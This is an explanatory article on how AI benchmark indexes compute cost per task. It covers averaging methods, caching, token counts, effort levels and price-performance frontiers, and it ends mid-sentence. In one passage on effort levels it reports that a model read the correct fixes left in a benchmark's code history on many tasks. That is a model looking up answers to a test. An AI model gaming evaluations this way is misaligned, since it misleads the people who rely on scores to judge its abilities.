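
A cache write is text that the provider stores for reuse. With Fable 5, writing a million tokens to the cache costs $12.50 and reading them back costs $1, compared with $10 for ordinary input. DoiT, a cloud services company, defines the cost of an attempt as the total token cost of every step the agent takes.

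An index also needs a way to combine its benchmarks. Suppose it has two, with equal weights:

| Benchmark | Tasks | Cost per task | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exam questions | 1,000 | $0.05 | $50 |
| Agent tasks | 100 | $5.00 | $500 |

A simple average divides the total bill by the total number of tasks: $550 ÷ 1,100 = $0.50. A weighted average first finds the cost per task on each benchmark and then applies the index weights: 0.5 × $0.05 + 0.5 × $5.00 = $2.53. The second figure is about five times the first, although the total bill is the same.

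The choice of average can also change which model looks cheaper. If another model costs $0.30 per exam question and $3.00 per agent task, its simple average is $0.55 and its weighted average is $1.65. It is more expensive than the first model by one method and cheaper by the other.

The weighted average matches an index score better because both reflect the same mix of work. In version 5.0.1 of the Intelligence Index, AA-Omniscience and HLE-Diamond make up 78% of the tasks but only 25% of the weight. A simple average would mostly reflect the cost of short questions, even though the score mostly depends on longer work.

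A drawback of weighting is that the result depends on what each benchmark counts as one task. Splitting each agent task in the example into two $2.50 tasks would lower the weighted average from $2.53 to $1.28, even though the work and the $550 bill would stay the same. A buyer also cannot multiply a weighted average by the number of tasks to get the total bill.

### Which average Artificial Analysis uses

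Artificial Analysis calculates cost per task as a weighted average. When it introduced the measure with version 4.1 in June 2026, it described a simple average, with total cost divided by the number of tasks. But its methodology page describes a weighted average, and according to its home page in August, it divides each evaluation's cost by its task count and then applies the index weight. In November, the trends page still described an average "across evaluations by index weight".

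The published figures also suggest that cost per task is not a simple average. In early September, Artificial Analysis listed a total cost of $3,013.30 for Astra and a cost per task of $1.67. Dividing the total by the number of tasks would give $1.67 only if the index had about 1,800 tasks. But Humanity's Last Exam, one of the nine tests at the time, had more than 2,000 questions on its own, and AA-Omniscience had thousands more, so a simple average would have been well under a dollar.

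Artificial Analysis probably used weights from the start and described them loosely in June. Switching from a simple to a weighted average would have raised every model's cost sharply, but GPT-5.5's cost stayed at $0.99 between June and July. On 30 July, the company announced a change to its cost method, but said this had raised costs only slightly and hardly affected how models compared, which doesn't sound like a switch to a weighted average.

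### Token counts and prices

Artificial Analysis takes token counts from each provider's API where it can. These are the right counts for calculating cost, because providers bill by them. In the rare cases where a provider reports no counts, Artificial Analysis counts the tokens itself with a standard tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens.

Evaluators usually calculate cost from the developer's own price. For a model that many companies host, they may use the median price across providers instead. If three companies would charge $1, $2 and $6 for the same task, the published cost would be $2, which is wrong for two of the three providers. A customer who picks the $1 provider may also get a less accurate copy of the model, as the Endpoint Accuracy Index has shown.

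The cost of running Fable 5 can include a second model's work, because some questions fall back to Opus 4.8. Artificial Analysis reported that running Humanity's Last Exam with Fable 5 cost about $2,200, including those questions. That is about a dollar per question, the highest cost of any model Artificial Analysis had tested on that exam.

### Assumptions about caching

The cache-hit rate is the share of cacheable input that the provider reads from its cache instead of processing again. It matters a great deal for agents, whose input is mostly resent history. For the agent task above, with 1 million input tokens and 10,000 output tokens at Astra's prices, the bill would be:

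| Cache-hit rate | Fresh input | Cached input | Output | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | $2.00 | $0.80 | $0.50 | $3.30 |
| 90% | $1.00 | $0.90 | $0.50 | $2.40 |
| 95% | $0.50 | $0.95 | $0.50 | $1.95 |

Going from 90% to 80% raises the cost by 38%, although the model does exactly the same work. (The table leaves out the premium for cache writes, which would widen the gap.)

Artificial Analysis takes the cache hit rate from separate multi-turn agent sessions rather than from the test run itself. According to its *Language Model API Performance Benchmarking Methodology*, it runs these sessions every six hours and calculates a representative recent rate for each provider's service. It then applies the model's typical rate to the token counts from the index.

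This is reasonable because stored text expires. For Claude Opus 5, it expires after five minutes, according to Artificial Analysis' *Opus 5* (2026). If a test run paused for too long between steps, the provider would charge for the whole history again, and that single measurement would make it look as if the model always cost that much.

A cache hit rate that is typical for benchmark agents may still be wrong for a particular buyer. The benchmark sessions use coding, office and automation tasks, in which the agent works through its steps without waiting for anyone. In a support chat where customers take ten minutes to reply, the cache could expire between messages. A company running such a chat should measure its own hit rate before relying on the published cost.

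### Repeats, wrong answers and failed calls

A model attempts each CritPt problem five times, but the published cost covers only one attempt. Artificial Analysis's definitions exclude repeats from both the total cost and the task count used for tokens per task. Including the repeats, which are run to make the score more precise, would make CritPt appear five times as expensive per task.

Wrong answers count in full, so a model that gives up quickly can look cheap. DoiT recommends dividing the bill by completed tasks instead.

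The evaluator automatically retries failed calls to a provider's API up to 30 times. It doesn't specify in its definitions whether it counts any tokens the provider charged for before a call failed, though this is unlikely to matter for a reliable service.

### What the figure leaves out

Cost per task covers tokens and nothing else, so several real expenses are missing.

The formula counts the tested model's tokens, but not those of the AI judges that grade its answers. Buyers don't pay for a benchmark's judges, but they do have to check the model's work somehow.

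If an employee costs $60 an hour, five minutes spent checking a model's output adds $5 to the cost of a task, which is more than Astra's $3.26 cost per task in September. For cheap models, checking could easily be most of the expense. A model that costs $2 more per task but saves three minutes of checking, worth $3, would be the better buy.

Artificial Analysis runs most of its agent tests in rented sandboxes, which are isolated computers where a model can work safely. Its cost-per-task formula excludes the rent, as well as fees for web searches and databases, which a company's own agent might use heavily. The index understates these fees partly because some of its tests, including AA-Briefcase, have no internet access.

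The calculation uses published prices. Large customers with negotiated rates, and customers who get a discount for work that can wait, will pay less than the index's figure.

Until 22 June, Anthropic included Fable 5 in several of its subscription plans, where it used up a customer's allowance twice as fast as Opus. A subscriber with allowance to spare paid nothing extra for a task, while the published cost was $3.25 per task. From 23 June, Anthropic required subscribers to buy credits for Fable, so they had to pay extra to use it.

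Some providers charge separately for keeping text in the cache. The published formula includes the price of writing to the cache but has no separate term for storage.

Some of these omissions make the figure too low and others make it too high. The first three are likely to matter most to a company building an agent, while the discounts and subscriptions are likely to matter most to a company that mainly wants a chat assistant.

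### How the cost changes when the model doesn't

The simplest reason for cost per task to fall is a price cut. When Anthropic released Fable 5.1, it reduced the price of cached input from $1 to $0.25 per million tokens and left the other prices alone. Artificial Analysis calculated that this reduced the cost of the same work from about $5.16 to $3.76 per task. That is a 27% saving, although the blended price fell by only 7%.

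The saving also shows roughly how much text agents reread. At $0.75 off per million cached tokens, saving $1.40 requires nearly 1.9 million cached tokens per task. Despite this saving, Fable 5.1 cost 20% more per task than Fable 5 because it wrote about 1.7 times as much.

OpenAI's November prices would have a similar effect. Artificial Analysis lists GPT-6.2 Astra at $8 for input and $40 for output, both 20% less than GPT-6 Astra, and at $0.40 for cached input, which is 60% less. The agent task with a 90% hit rate would cost $1.56 instead of $2.40, or 35% less, if both models used the same number of tokens.

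Adding a test to the index can change cost per task more than any of these price cuts. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that an average AA-Briefcase task cost $17.79 with Opus 5 and $22.30 with Fable 5. The benchmark joined the index in September with a weight of 15%. At the July costs, it would contribute $2.67 to Opus 5's cost per task, more than the previous total of $2.34. If today's 5,156 tasks were all weighted equally, AA-Briefcase's 91 office tasks would contribute only about $0.31.

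The next version of the index raised costs again. Tests in which the model works as an agent on office tasks, code or scientific research went from 40% of the weight in version 4.3 to 60% in version 5. Here are the published costs at max effort:

| Index version | Claude Fable 5.1 | GPT-6 Astra | Fable ÷ Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.1.1 (early September) | $3.76 | $1.67 | 2.3 |
| 4.3 (9 September) | $7.63 | $3.26 | 2.3 |
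| 5 (27 October) | $13.04 | $6.24 | 2.1 |

Both models' costs more than tripled, but the ratio between them hardly changed. For this pair, at least, the ratio is much more informative than the dollar amounts. A buyer who compared Astra's $6.24 with Fable's $3.76 from September would wrongly conclude that Fable is cheaper.

Comparing costs per task requires checking the effort setting as well as the date. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.1* page has listed a cost of $10.85 per task, but the page covers five effort settings, so the difference from $13.04 may reflect a different setting rather than a price cut or a change of method.

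### Why Claude Fable 5 became 50 cents cheaper

In June 2026, Artificial Analysis listed Fable 5 at $3.25 per task. Its *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026), published on 17 July, gave the cost as $2.75. By September, the cost had risen to $3.14.

| Date | Fable 5 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 June | $3.25 | $1.78 | $0.99 | – |
| 17 July | $2.75 | $1.80 | $0.99 | – |
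| 24 July | $2.75 | $1.80 | – | $2.03 |
| 1 September | $3.14 | – | – | $2.34 |

Artificial Analysis gives no reason for the July drop in either announcement, and nothing in its methodology's version history would explain it. The published figures rule out some explanations.

A price cut can't be the cause, because Fable 5's prices for input, output and cached input were the same in June as on 1 September, when Artificial Analysis compared them with Fable 5.1's. The costs of Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 barely moved, so a general change in the method is also unlikely.

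Artificial Analysis had recorded fallbacks from Fable to Opus 4.8, which cost less, in only about 8% of tasks. Saving 50 cents through more fallbacks would have meant sending roughly another third of Fable's tasks to Opus 4.8.

A new estimate of the cache-hit rate is a more plausible explanation. Each million tokens that moves from fresh to cached input saves $9, so saving 50 cents per task means moving about 56,000 tokens. If Fable 5 reread about as much text as Fable 5.1 did, its hit rate needed to rise by only about three percentage points. The timing also fits, because Anthropic suspended access to the model in June, which would have prevented new measurements, and had restored it by July. Artificial Analysis could also have rerun some of the tests and got shorter answers. It has published nothing that confirms either explanation.

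The later rise is easier to explain. Between late July and 1 September, Fable 5's cost rose by 14% and Opus 5's by 15%. Going by the company's description, the 30 July change in method would produce similar increases for both models. Artificial Analysis also introduced a new version of the customer-service test on 6 August, which may have contributed, since that test had 14% of the weight.

The $2.75 figure is 15% lower than the $3.25 figure, even though the model's name and prices are the same. A difference of that size between rival models shouldn't decide a purchase unless the evaluator calculated both costs at the same time.

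### How others define cost

ARC Prize calculates cost per task without index weights, because each of its charts covers a single benchmark. But the costs on one chart can be measured differently. The cost for commercial models is the API charge, while the cost for entries in ARC Prize's Kaggle contest comes from a computing budget of $50 for 120 tasks, or about $0.42 per task. The contest figure is a limit on spending for rented computing and doesn't include a provider's profit margin on tokens.

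Some of the costs are also estimates. According to its notes, ARC Prize estimated the cost of one OpenAI model's result from the prices of another, o1-pro. It used Gemini 3 Pro's prices to set provisional costs for a model that hadn't been released.

Unfinished runs can also distort cost per task. ARC Prize marks tasks a model didn't finish as incorrect, but its leaderboard notes don't give a formula for the cost. If a model spends $370 on 37 tasks and never completes the other 63, dividing by the finished tasks gives a cost of $10 per task, while dividing by all 100 gives $3.70. The second method would make an unreliable system look cheap, so readers should check for unfinished runs before comparing costs.

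Zhu estimated that quality-adjusted prices per token were falling by about half each year. For each task, buyers pay the token price multiplied by the number of tokens the task takes. This cost had stopped falling because reasoning models increased their token use faster than providers cut prices.

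## How token use drives cost per task

OpenAI charges 2.5 times as much per token for GPT-6 Astra as for GPT-5.6 Sol, the model it replaced. But a task with Astra cost 75% more on one version of the Intelligence Index, 60% more on another and only 15% more on a coding index, because Astra used fewer tokens than Sol. The size of that reduction varied with the kind of work.

### Price ratio times token ratio

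If two models have the same price structure and use the same mix of tokens, then:

cost ratio = price ratio × token ratio

The same price structure means that every rate differs by the same factor. Astra and Sol meet this condition exactly. Sol cost $4 per million tokens for input and $20 for output, against Astra's $10 and $50, and Artificial Analysis lists the same cache terms for both. Dividing the cost ratio by 2.5 therefore gives Astra's token use as a share of Sol's:

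| Workload | Astra's cost ÷ Sol's | Implied token use |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Index 4.1.1 | 1.75 | 70% |
| Intelligence Index 4.3 | 1.60 | 64% |
| Coding Agent Index, launch day | about 1.0 | 40% |
| Coding Agent Index, 9 September | 1.15 | 46% |

The first cost ratio comes from TNW, and the launch-day coding ratio comes from a summary that Willison quoted. If the two models use different mixes of tokens, the last column shows what Astra's tokens would have cost at Sol's prices, as a percentage of Sol's bill. Astra is cheaper than Sol only where that figure is below 40%.

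The workload matters partly because expensive tests have the most effect on the average cost. Suppose Astra uses 90% of Sol's tokens on exam questions and 46% on agent tasks. If Sol costs $0.20 per question and $4.00 per agent task, Astra costs $0.45 and $4.60. If an index weights the two equally, Astra's average cost is 20% higher than Sol's ($2.53 against $2.10). If the index puts 90% of its weight on exam questions, Astra's average cost is 49% higher ($0.87 against $0.58). This may be why the gap narrowed between versions 4.1.1 and 4.3, since the later version gave more weight to long office projects.

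The coding result doesn't fit the simple rule. Artificial Analysis says Astra used a third of Sol's tokens per coding task, which should have made it 17% cheaper (2.5 × ⅓ = 0.83), but it cost 15% more. The mix of tokens must have changed. These invented token counts would produce roughly the published costs, leaving out fresh input:

| | Cached input | Output | Total tokens | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
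| GPT-5.6 Sol | 10.4 million | 100,000 | 10.5 million | $6.16 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3.43 million | 73,000 | 3.5 million | $7.08 |

Here Astra rereads a third as much text but writes nearly three-quarters as much, so most of the tokens it saves are the cheapest kind. If "a third of the tokens" referred only to output, the explanation would instead be that input fell less than output.

### When the cheaper model costs more

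Token use can outweigh even a large difference in price. On one competition mathematics question that both models got right, GPT-5.2 produced 1,023 output tokens and Google's Gemini 3 Flash produced 12,335. Flash's output price was about a fifth of GPT-5.2's ($3 against $14), but Flash used 12 times as many tokens, so its answer cost about 2.6 times as much.

The example comes from *The Price Reversal Phenomenon* (2026), in which Chen, Zhang and colleagues tested how often list prices put models in the wrong order. They ran eight models on 11,872 questions from nine benchmarks and defined each model's list price as its input price plus its output price. They compared every pair of models on each benchmark, and in 55 of the 252 comparisons (21.8%), the model with the lower list price cost more to run. Over all nine benchmarks, Flash cost $643 and GPT-5.2 cost $527.

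Reasoning tokens were the main cause of the reversals. When the team recalculated costs with those tokens priced at zero, the average number of reversals per benchmark fell from 6.1 to 1.8.

In the paper's cost table, 25 of the 55 reversals behind the 21.8% figure involve Claude Haiku 4.5, which the team ran without extended thinking. These include the largest reversal, in which Flash cost 28 times as much as Haiku. Another 16 come from two pairs with similar list prices: GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which were 12.5% apart, and Kimi K2.5 and Flash, which were 3% apart. Few buyers would expect list prices that close to predict which model costs less to run. Excluding the Haiku comparisons and these two pairs leaves 14 reversals in 171 comparisons, or 8%. Some of the 14 are still very large. On MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge test, Flash cost 6.2 times as much as GPT-5.2.

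In May 2026, Chen and colleagues extended the study to 12 benchmarks, including agent tasks, and the share of reversals rose to 32%. They traced the reversals to the number of turns as well as to reasoning, since one model sometimes took ten times as many turns as another on the same query. Moon (2026) points out in *The Price of Thinking* that the study analyses cost separately from quality, so it can't establish whether the extra spending produced better answers.

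Open-weights models may be especially likely to use many tokens per task. Nous Research's *Measuring Thinking Efficiency in Reasoning Models* found that they used 1.5 to 4 times as many tokens as closed models, and up to 10 times as many on simple knowledge questions. A model with a third of another's price per token costs just as much per task if it uses three times as many tokens.

### Splitting one bill

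On version 4.3 of the index, Astra at max effort used 27,000 output tokens per task. At $50 per million, those tokens cost $1.35, or 41% of its $3.26 cost per task. The other $1.91 must be almost entirely for input and caching.

This subtraction works only if the token figure is weighted by benchmark, as cost per task is. It almost certainly is. The Spanish edition of Artificial Analysis' page on Astra gives a total of 60 million output tokens, presumably at max effort. If 27,000 tokens per task were a simple average, that total would imply only about 2,200 tasks, far fewer than the index had.

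At a 90% cache-hit rate, Astra's input costs an average of $1.90 per million tokens, so $1.91 pays for about a million. By that estimate, the model used roughly 37 input tokens for every output token, but input made up only about three-fifths of the cost.

By the same split, Claude Fable 5.1 cost $3.90 for 78,000 output tokens and $3.73 for everything else. This split is approximate because of Fable's fallback models. Fable's output cost 2.9 times as much as Astra's, but the rest of its bill was only about twice as large. Fable's cached input cost a quarter as much as Astra's. Because the two price structures differed, the output-token ratio alone overestimates the difference in total cost.

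### Why input grows so fast

Suppose each turn adds 2,000 tokens to the history that the harness resends. The first call sends 2,000, the second 4,000 and the third 6,000. After n turns, the total is:

input tokens = 2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + n) = 1,000 × n × (n + 1)

Doubling the number of turns therefore roughly quadruples the input. The table applies the formula to the average turns per task that Artificial Analysis reported on GDPval-AA, using Astra's prices throughout:

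| Turns | Models with that average | Input tokens | Cost without caching | Cost with the 90% discount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | GPT-6 Astra | 600,000 | $6.00 | $1.03 |
| 45 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.07 million | $20.70 | $2.88 |
| 60 | Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Opus 5 | 3.66 million | $36.60 | $4.74 |

The discounted column assumes that only the 2,000 new tokens on each turn are charged at the full rate, and leaves out the surcharge for cache writes. Caching removes 83% to 87% of the input cost, but the bill still grows faster than the number of turns: a 60-turn task has 2.5 times as many turns as a 24-turn task but costs 4.6 times as much after the discount. After 21 turns, rereading old text at $1 per million tokens has cost as much as reading new text at $10 per million.

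At Sol's own prices, its 45 turns would cost $1.15 in input, slightly more than the $1.03 for Astra's 24 turns. Astra's shorter runs would offset the whole price increase, at least for input. But real turns vary in length, and a model that takes fewer turns may use more tokens in each.

Estimating input from the average number of turns also gives too low a figure when tasks vary in length. If half of Astra's tasks took 4 turns and half took 44, the average would still be 24 turns, but the average input would be 1 million tokens instead of 600,000.

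Measurements of real agents show the same pattern. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, ran eight models on 500 software problems, four times each. In a breakdown of Claude Sonnet 4.5's runs, cached input was the largest expense in every phase, even though it had the lowest price per token. The cost of rereading rose steadily, and costs jumped when the agent opened new files, ran tests or wrote long scripts.

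### Paying for more effort

Reasoning effort raises output directly. These are Artificial Analysis' figures for Astra on the current version of the index:

| Reasoning effort | Index score | Output tokens for the whole index |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 43 | 10.3 million |
| Medium | 52 | 18.2 million |
| High | 55 | 25.6 million |
| Extra high | 55 | 32.3 million |
| Max | 57 | 54.3 million |

Going from low to medium gained nine points for 7.9 million tokens. Going from extra high to max gained two points for 22 million.

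In agent work, higher effort can also mean more turns. Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, compared costs on tasks that a model solved at every effort level, so that extra successes couldn't explain the extra spending. On SWE-Bench Pro, a software engineering benchmark, GPT-5.6 Sol's average cost rose from $0.27 at low effort to $1.24 at extra high. The number of model calls rose from 14.7 to 28.4, and input charges from $0.17 to $0.60. Input charges grew by a factor of 3.5, roughly the square of the 1.9-fold increase in calls.

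Some of that extra work was probably searching for the answer. The original benchmark left the correct fixes in the code's history, and Sol read the relevant fix on 16% of tasks at low effort and 75% at extra high. The cost comparison used this version, so the increase may differ on tasks where the answer isn't available to look up.

Turning reasoning off doesn't reliably save money either. On tasks that GPT-5.6 Luna always solved, it cost 4.6 times as much with no reasoning as at low effort, and made 21.5 calls instead of 5.4. Astra's ARC-AGI-3 runs without reasoning also cost more than its max-effort runs.

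Sun and colleagues suggest starting at the lowest effort and retrying at the highest only if a check shows the first attempt failed. On Terminal-Bench, this raised Sol's success rate from 83.0% to 88.6% and cut its cost by 17%, compared with always using the highest effort. The comparison slightly favors this method because it allows a second attempt, while the alternative allows only one. The method also needs a reliable check, which is easy to imagine for code with good tests but much harder for a market report.

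### Failed attempts and expensive runs

Agents often use more tokens on tasks they can't solve. Bai and colleagues compared 230 problems that every model solved with 100 that none solved. GPT-5 used less than half a million extra tokens on the unsolved problems, while Kimi K2 used about 2 million extra. The unsolved problems were presumably harder, but the difference between the two models suggests that some models are much slower to stop.

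Across four runs of the same problem, success rates rose slightly from the cheapest run to the second cheapest, then levelled off. Agents reopened and re-edited files more often in the expensive runs.

A buyer who retries until a task succeeds also pays for the failed attempts. If a successful attempt costs $2, a failed one costs $4, and 60% of attempts succeed, the average attempt costs $2.80, but each completed task costs an average of $4.67.

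Costs also vary by chance. When the same problem was run four times, the most expensive run typically cost about twice as much as the cheapest, and in extreme cases it used 30 times as many tokens. In Chen and colleagues' study, repeated runs of a single mathematics question differed by a factor of up to 9.7 in reasoning tokens.

A few tasks can account for much of the cost of a small test. Claude Fable 5 solved all 30 problems of a mathematics contest when Moon tested it. The median problem cost $0.10, while the most expensive cost $1.99, or 31% of the total.

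Moon also compared Claude Sonnet 5's default effort setting, which is high, with an explicit request for high effort. The two should cost the same, but over 150 calls each, the explicit requests cost 15% more, and the 95% interval for the difference excluded zero. The settings may differ in some undocumented way, but timing could also have played a part, because the explicit request always went into the queue first.

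The average cost over many tasks is steadier than the cost of a single task. If repeated runs of a task vary with a standard deviation of a third of its cost, the average over 91 equally expensive tasks has a standard error of about 3.5%. That is precise enough to measure a twofold difference between models well, but not a difference of a few per cent. The error is larger if a handful of tasks account for most of the spending.

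### When the same text becomes more tokens

With differences between tokenizers taken into account, the rule for models with the same price structure and mix of tokens has three factors:

cost ratio = price ratio × ratio of tokens per page × ratio of pages

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7, it said the new tokenizer would turn the same input into 1.0 to 1.35 times as many tokens, depending on the content. Willison tested one long set of instructions and got 7,335 tokens with Opus 4.7 and 5,039 with Opus 4.6, a ratio of 1.46. The list price per token stayed the same, so processing those instructions cost 46% more. At a ratio of 1.35, a model has to process 26% less text to keep the cost the same. However, Anthropic said token use improved overall on its internal coding test.

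Claude Sonnet 5 had a similar change. According to Willison, it split the same text into about 30% more tokens than Sonnet 4.6 did, at the same standard price of $3 for input and $15 for output. An introductory discount of a third made the same text about 13% cheaper until the end of August, after which it cost about 30% more than with Sonnet 4.6.

Raw token counts are therefore a poor measure of how concisely a model works. Some of the gap between Fable's 78,000 output tokens and Astra's 27,000 may come from their tokenizers. If Fable's tokenizer produced 1.35 times as many tokens as Astra's for the same text, Fable's output would equal about 58,000 of Astra's tokens, still more than twice Astra's total. The 1.35 comes from Anthropic's comparison of its own models, so the true adjustment could be larger or smaller. When Artificial Analysis measures speed, it avoids this problem by converting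 every model's output into OpenAI tokens.

At low effort, Sonnet 5 cost $0.51 per task on version 4.3.2 of the index and Astra cost $0.82, according to Artificial Analysis. Astra's list price was 3.3 times Sonnet's, but its cost per task was 1.6 times as high. If their cache discounts are alike, Sonnet used about twice as many tokens as Astra, though some of the difference may come from Sonnet's new tokenizer splitting the same words into more tokens.

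## What a price-performance chart shows and leaves out

On 17 July 2026, Artificial Analysis published enough scores and costs to work out by hand which leading models were on the Pareto frontier. (GPT-5.5's score is from June, when Artificial Analysis (2026) tested it on the same version of the index.)

| Model and effort | Index score | Cost per task | On the frontier? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna (max) | 51 | $0.21 | Yes |
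| Muse Spark 1.1 (extra high) | 51 | $0.26 | No |
| Grok 4.5 (high) | 54 | $0.31 | Yes |
| GLM-5.2 (max) | 51 | $0.32 | No |
| Kimi K3 | 57 | $0.94 | Yes |
| GPT-5.5 (extra high) | 55 | $0.99 | No |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (max) | 59 | $1.04 | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (max) | 56 | $1.80 | No |
| Claude Fable 5 (max) | 60 | $2.75 | Yes |

The method keeps the cheapest model and each other model that scores higher than all the cheaper ones. Five of the nine qualify. GPT-5.6 Terra scored 55, but the announcement gave no cost for it. At any cost between $0.31 and $0.94, it would also qualify, making six.

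The frontier compares single models, but a buyer can use more than one. Sending three-fifths of the tasks to Sol and the rest to Grok would give an average score of 57 for about $0.75 per task, less than Kimi K3's $0.94. (This treats the index as a simple average over tasks, which is only roughly true.)

### The scale and the green box

Willison (2026) described the chart as it looked two weeks later. The score runs up the side from 20 to 65, and the cost runs along the bottom from $0.02 to $3 on a logarithmic scale, where equal distances represent equal ratios. On an ordinary scale, every model under $0.30 would fall in the leftmost tenth of the chart, but the logarithmic scale gives those models more than half the width.

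The drawback is that expensive steps look small. Going from Luna to Grok costs $0.10 more per task, and going from Sol to Fable costs $1.71 more. The second step is 17 times as large in dollars but only 2.5 times as wide on the chart. A company with 10,000 tasks a month would pay $17,100 more per month for Fable than for Sol, for a score one point higher.

The chart also has a green box in the upper left, labelled "Most attractive quadrant". BigStupidJellyfish (2025) argues in *Minding your Quadrants*, a blog post about similar charts, that the box's boundaries are arbitrary. The box can exclude a very good small model or a very capable expensive one. In one of the post's examples, it contained no models.

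The choice of scale alone can move such a box. If its boundary ran through the middle of the cost axis, it would fall at about $0.24 on a logarithmic scale and $1.51 on a linear one. On the logarithmic scale, Luna would be "attractive" and Muse Spark would not, although their costs differ by five cents. The blog post recommends looking instead at the Pareto frontier, which is the whole upper-left edge of the data.

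That edge depends on which models the chart includes. In September, the default chart on Artificial Analysis' *AI Model & API Providers Analysis* page showed 24 of 644 models, though readers could add others.

### Five dots against one

A model shown at several effort levels can fill much of the frontier even if a rival is better at every level. In this invented example, B always scores higher than A and costs less:

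| Effort | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 40 for $0.50 | 41 for $0.45 |
| Medium | 45 for $1.00 | 46 for $0.90 |
| High | 50 for $2.00 | 51 for $1.80 |
| Max | 53 for $4.00 | 54 for $3.60 |

B has every point on the frontier when the chart shows all eight results. If the chart shows A at every level but B only at max, A has three of the frontier's four points.

This matters for claims such as the one in Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) that every effort level of Astra was on the frontier. Astra's advantage was probably real, because its main rivals had also been tested at several levels. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.1 vs Claude Opus 5* shows that both Claude models were tested at five settings. At low effort, Fable cost $2.37 and Opus $1.10, both more than Astra's $0.82.

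A chart that shows models only at maximum effort can also make a good model look like poor value. In July, Claude Opus 5 at max effort cost $2.03 per task, against $1.80 for Opus 4.8, so such a chart would have made it look like a more expensive upgrade. But Artificial Analysis found that Opus 5 at its high and extra-high settings could beat Opus 4.8 for less money.

A fair chart would show every effort level of every model, or one level per model chosen by the same rule. It is better to join each model's results with a line and compare scores at the same cost than to match levels by name, because "low" cost nearly three times as much with Fable as with Astra. The right place to make this comparison is Artificial Analysis's separate chart, which shows all the effort levels of selected models. For people who never change the effort level, the default is the most relevant one. Astra's default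 is medium, which scores 52 on the current index, five points below max.

Full coverage takes time and money. ARC Prize tested Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3 only at high effort because it had a short testing window.

Counting dots is also a poor way to decide which company leads. In November, Artificial Analysis reported that OpenAI occupied most of the frontier and shared it only with Anthropic and Meta. A company with several models at five settings each can hold many places on the frontier within a narrow range of costs. The share of the cost range in which a company has the best model would be more informative.

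A point may not stay on the frontier for long, either. On 29 September, 20 days after the announcement about Astra, Artificial Analysis reported that GPT-6.1 Sol scored 52, one point less than Astra at max effort, and cost $0.72. It was cheaper than Astra at low effort and scored at least as high as Astra at every setting below max. Based on the rounded scores, four of Astra's five settings had dropped off the frontier.

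### How chance adds models to the frontier

Suppose ten models are equally good but have different costs. Only the cheapest belongs on the frontier. If each measured score includes some random error, a more expensive model joins the frontier whenever its score happens to beat those of all the cheaper ones. The second-cheapest has a one in two chance of doing so, the third one in three, and so on:

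expected number on the frontier = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/10 ≈ 2.9

About two of the three models on this chart would be there by luck. The chart would also make more expensive models look better when they aren't. The size of the error would affect how far apart the models that got there by luck appear, but not how many there are.

Errors can also remove a model that belongs on the frontier, if a cheaper one scores too high by chance. In July, Fable 5 cost 2.6 times as much as Sol and stayed on the frontier only because it scored one point higher. A week later, Artificial Analysis described a one-point gap between Opus 5 and Fable 5 as "effectively tied". By that standard, Fable 5 and Sol were also tied, so Fable 5's place on the frontier was not secure.

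The same thing can happen between two settings of one model. On version 4.3 of the index, Astra scored 51 at high effort and 52 at extra high, and both were on the frontier. On the current version, Artificial Analysis scores both settings 55, although extra high uses 26% more output tokens. So extra high has probably lost its place on the frontier, though a few tenths of a point could restore it.

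A cautious reader could ignore any step of less than two points. In the July table, that would remove only Fable. An evaluator could do better by recalculating the chart many times with the scores varied within their margins of error, then publishing how often each model is on the frontier.

### What a success costs

The costs on the chart are per attempt. If a buyer can recognise a failure and try again, and each attempt has the same chance of success whatever happened before, a success takes an average of 1 ÷ pass rate attempts. So:

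cost per success = cost per attempt ÷ pass rate

ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) also lists Claude Opus 4.8's results on ARC-AGI-2, an earlier set of puzzles. The last two columns below follow from those results:

| Effort | Pass rate | Cost per attempt | Cost per success | Cost of each extra success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 62.22% | $1.68 | $2.70 | – |
| Medium | 71.67% | $2.39 | $3.33 | $7.51 |
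| High | 72.08% | $2.74 | $3.80 | $85 |

The last column divides the increase in cost by the increase in pass rate. Going from medium to high costs $0.35 more per attempt and gains 0.41 percentage points, and $0.35 ÷ 0.0041 is about $85. The average cost of a success rises by only 47 cents on that step, which makes high effort look much better value than it is. (ARC Prize gave no score for max effort, because the run didn't finish after repeated API timeouts.)

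The $85 figure is very uncertain because it rests on a gain of 0.41 points, which is half a task on a test of 120 tasks, the size of the public version. When ARC Prize ran the later Opus 5 on those public tasks at high and max effort, the two settings had different outcomes on about ten tasks. If medium and high effort differed as often with Opus 4.8, the 95% interval for the gain would run from about −5 to +6 points. Each extra success could then cost as little as $6, or high effort could cost more without solving more tasks. The $7.51 figure for the first step is more reliable because it rests on a gain of 9.45 points.

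These results are from June 2026 and no longer represent the best models. By November, the highest score on ARC-AGI-2 was 95.8%.

### Research on cost per success

In 1957, the economist M. J. Farrell used frontiers of this kind to compare how efficiently producers turn inputs into outputs. In 2024, Sayash Kapoor and colleagues argued in *AI Agents That Matter* for plotting AI agents' accuracy against their cost, partly because an agent can raise its accuracy just by making more attempts.

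*Cost-of-Pass* (Erol, El and colleagues, 2025) applies Farrell's approach to language models. It calculates the cost per success separately for each problem, which can make a big difference. Suppose an attempt costs $1 and a model solves one problem 90% of the time and another 10% of the time. Dividing $1 by the average pass rate of 50% gives $2 per success. But retrying until both problems are solved costs an average of $1.11 for the first and $10 for the second, or $5.56 per problem.

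If a model never solves a problem, the cost of a success is infinite. The researchers therefore add a human expert as an alternative and take whichever is cheaper. With an expert available at $4, the second problem above would go to the expert, and the average would fall to $2.56.

Their results for 2024 and early 2025 show why no model is the best value for everything. These are the average costs per problem when a buyer can use either the model or an expert:

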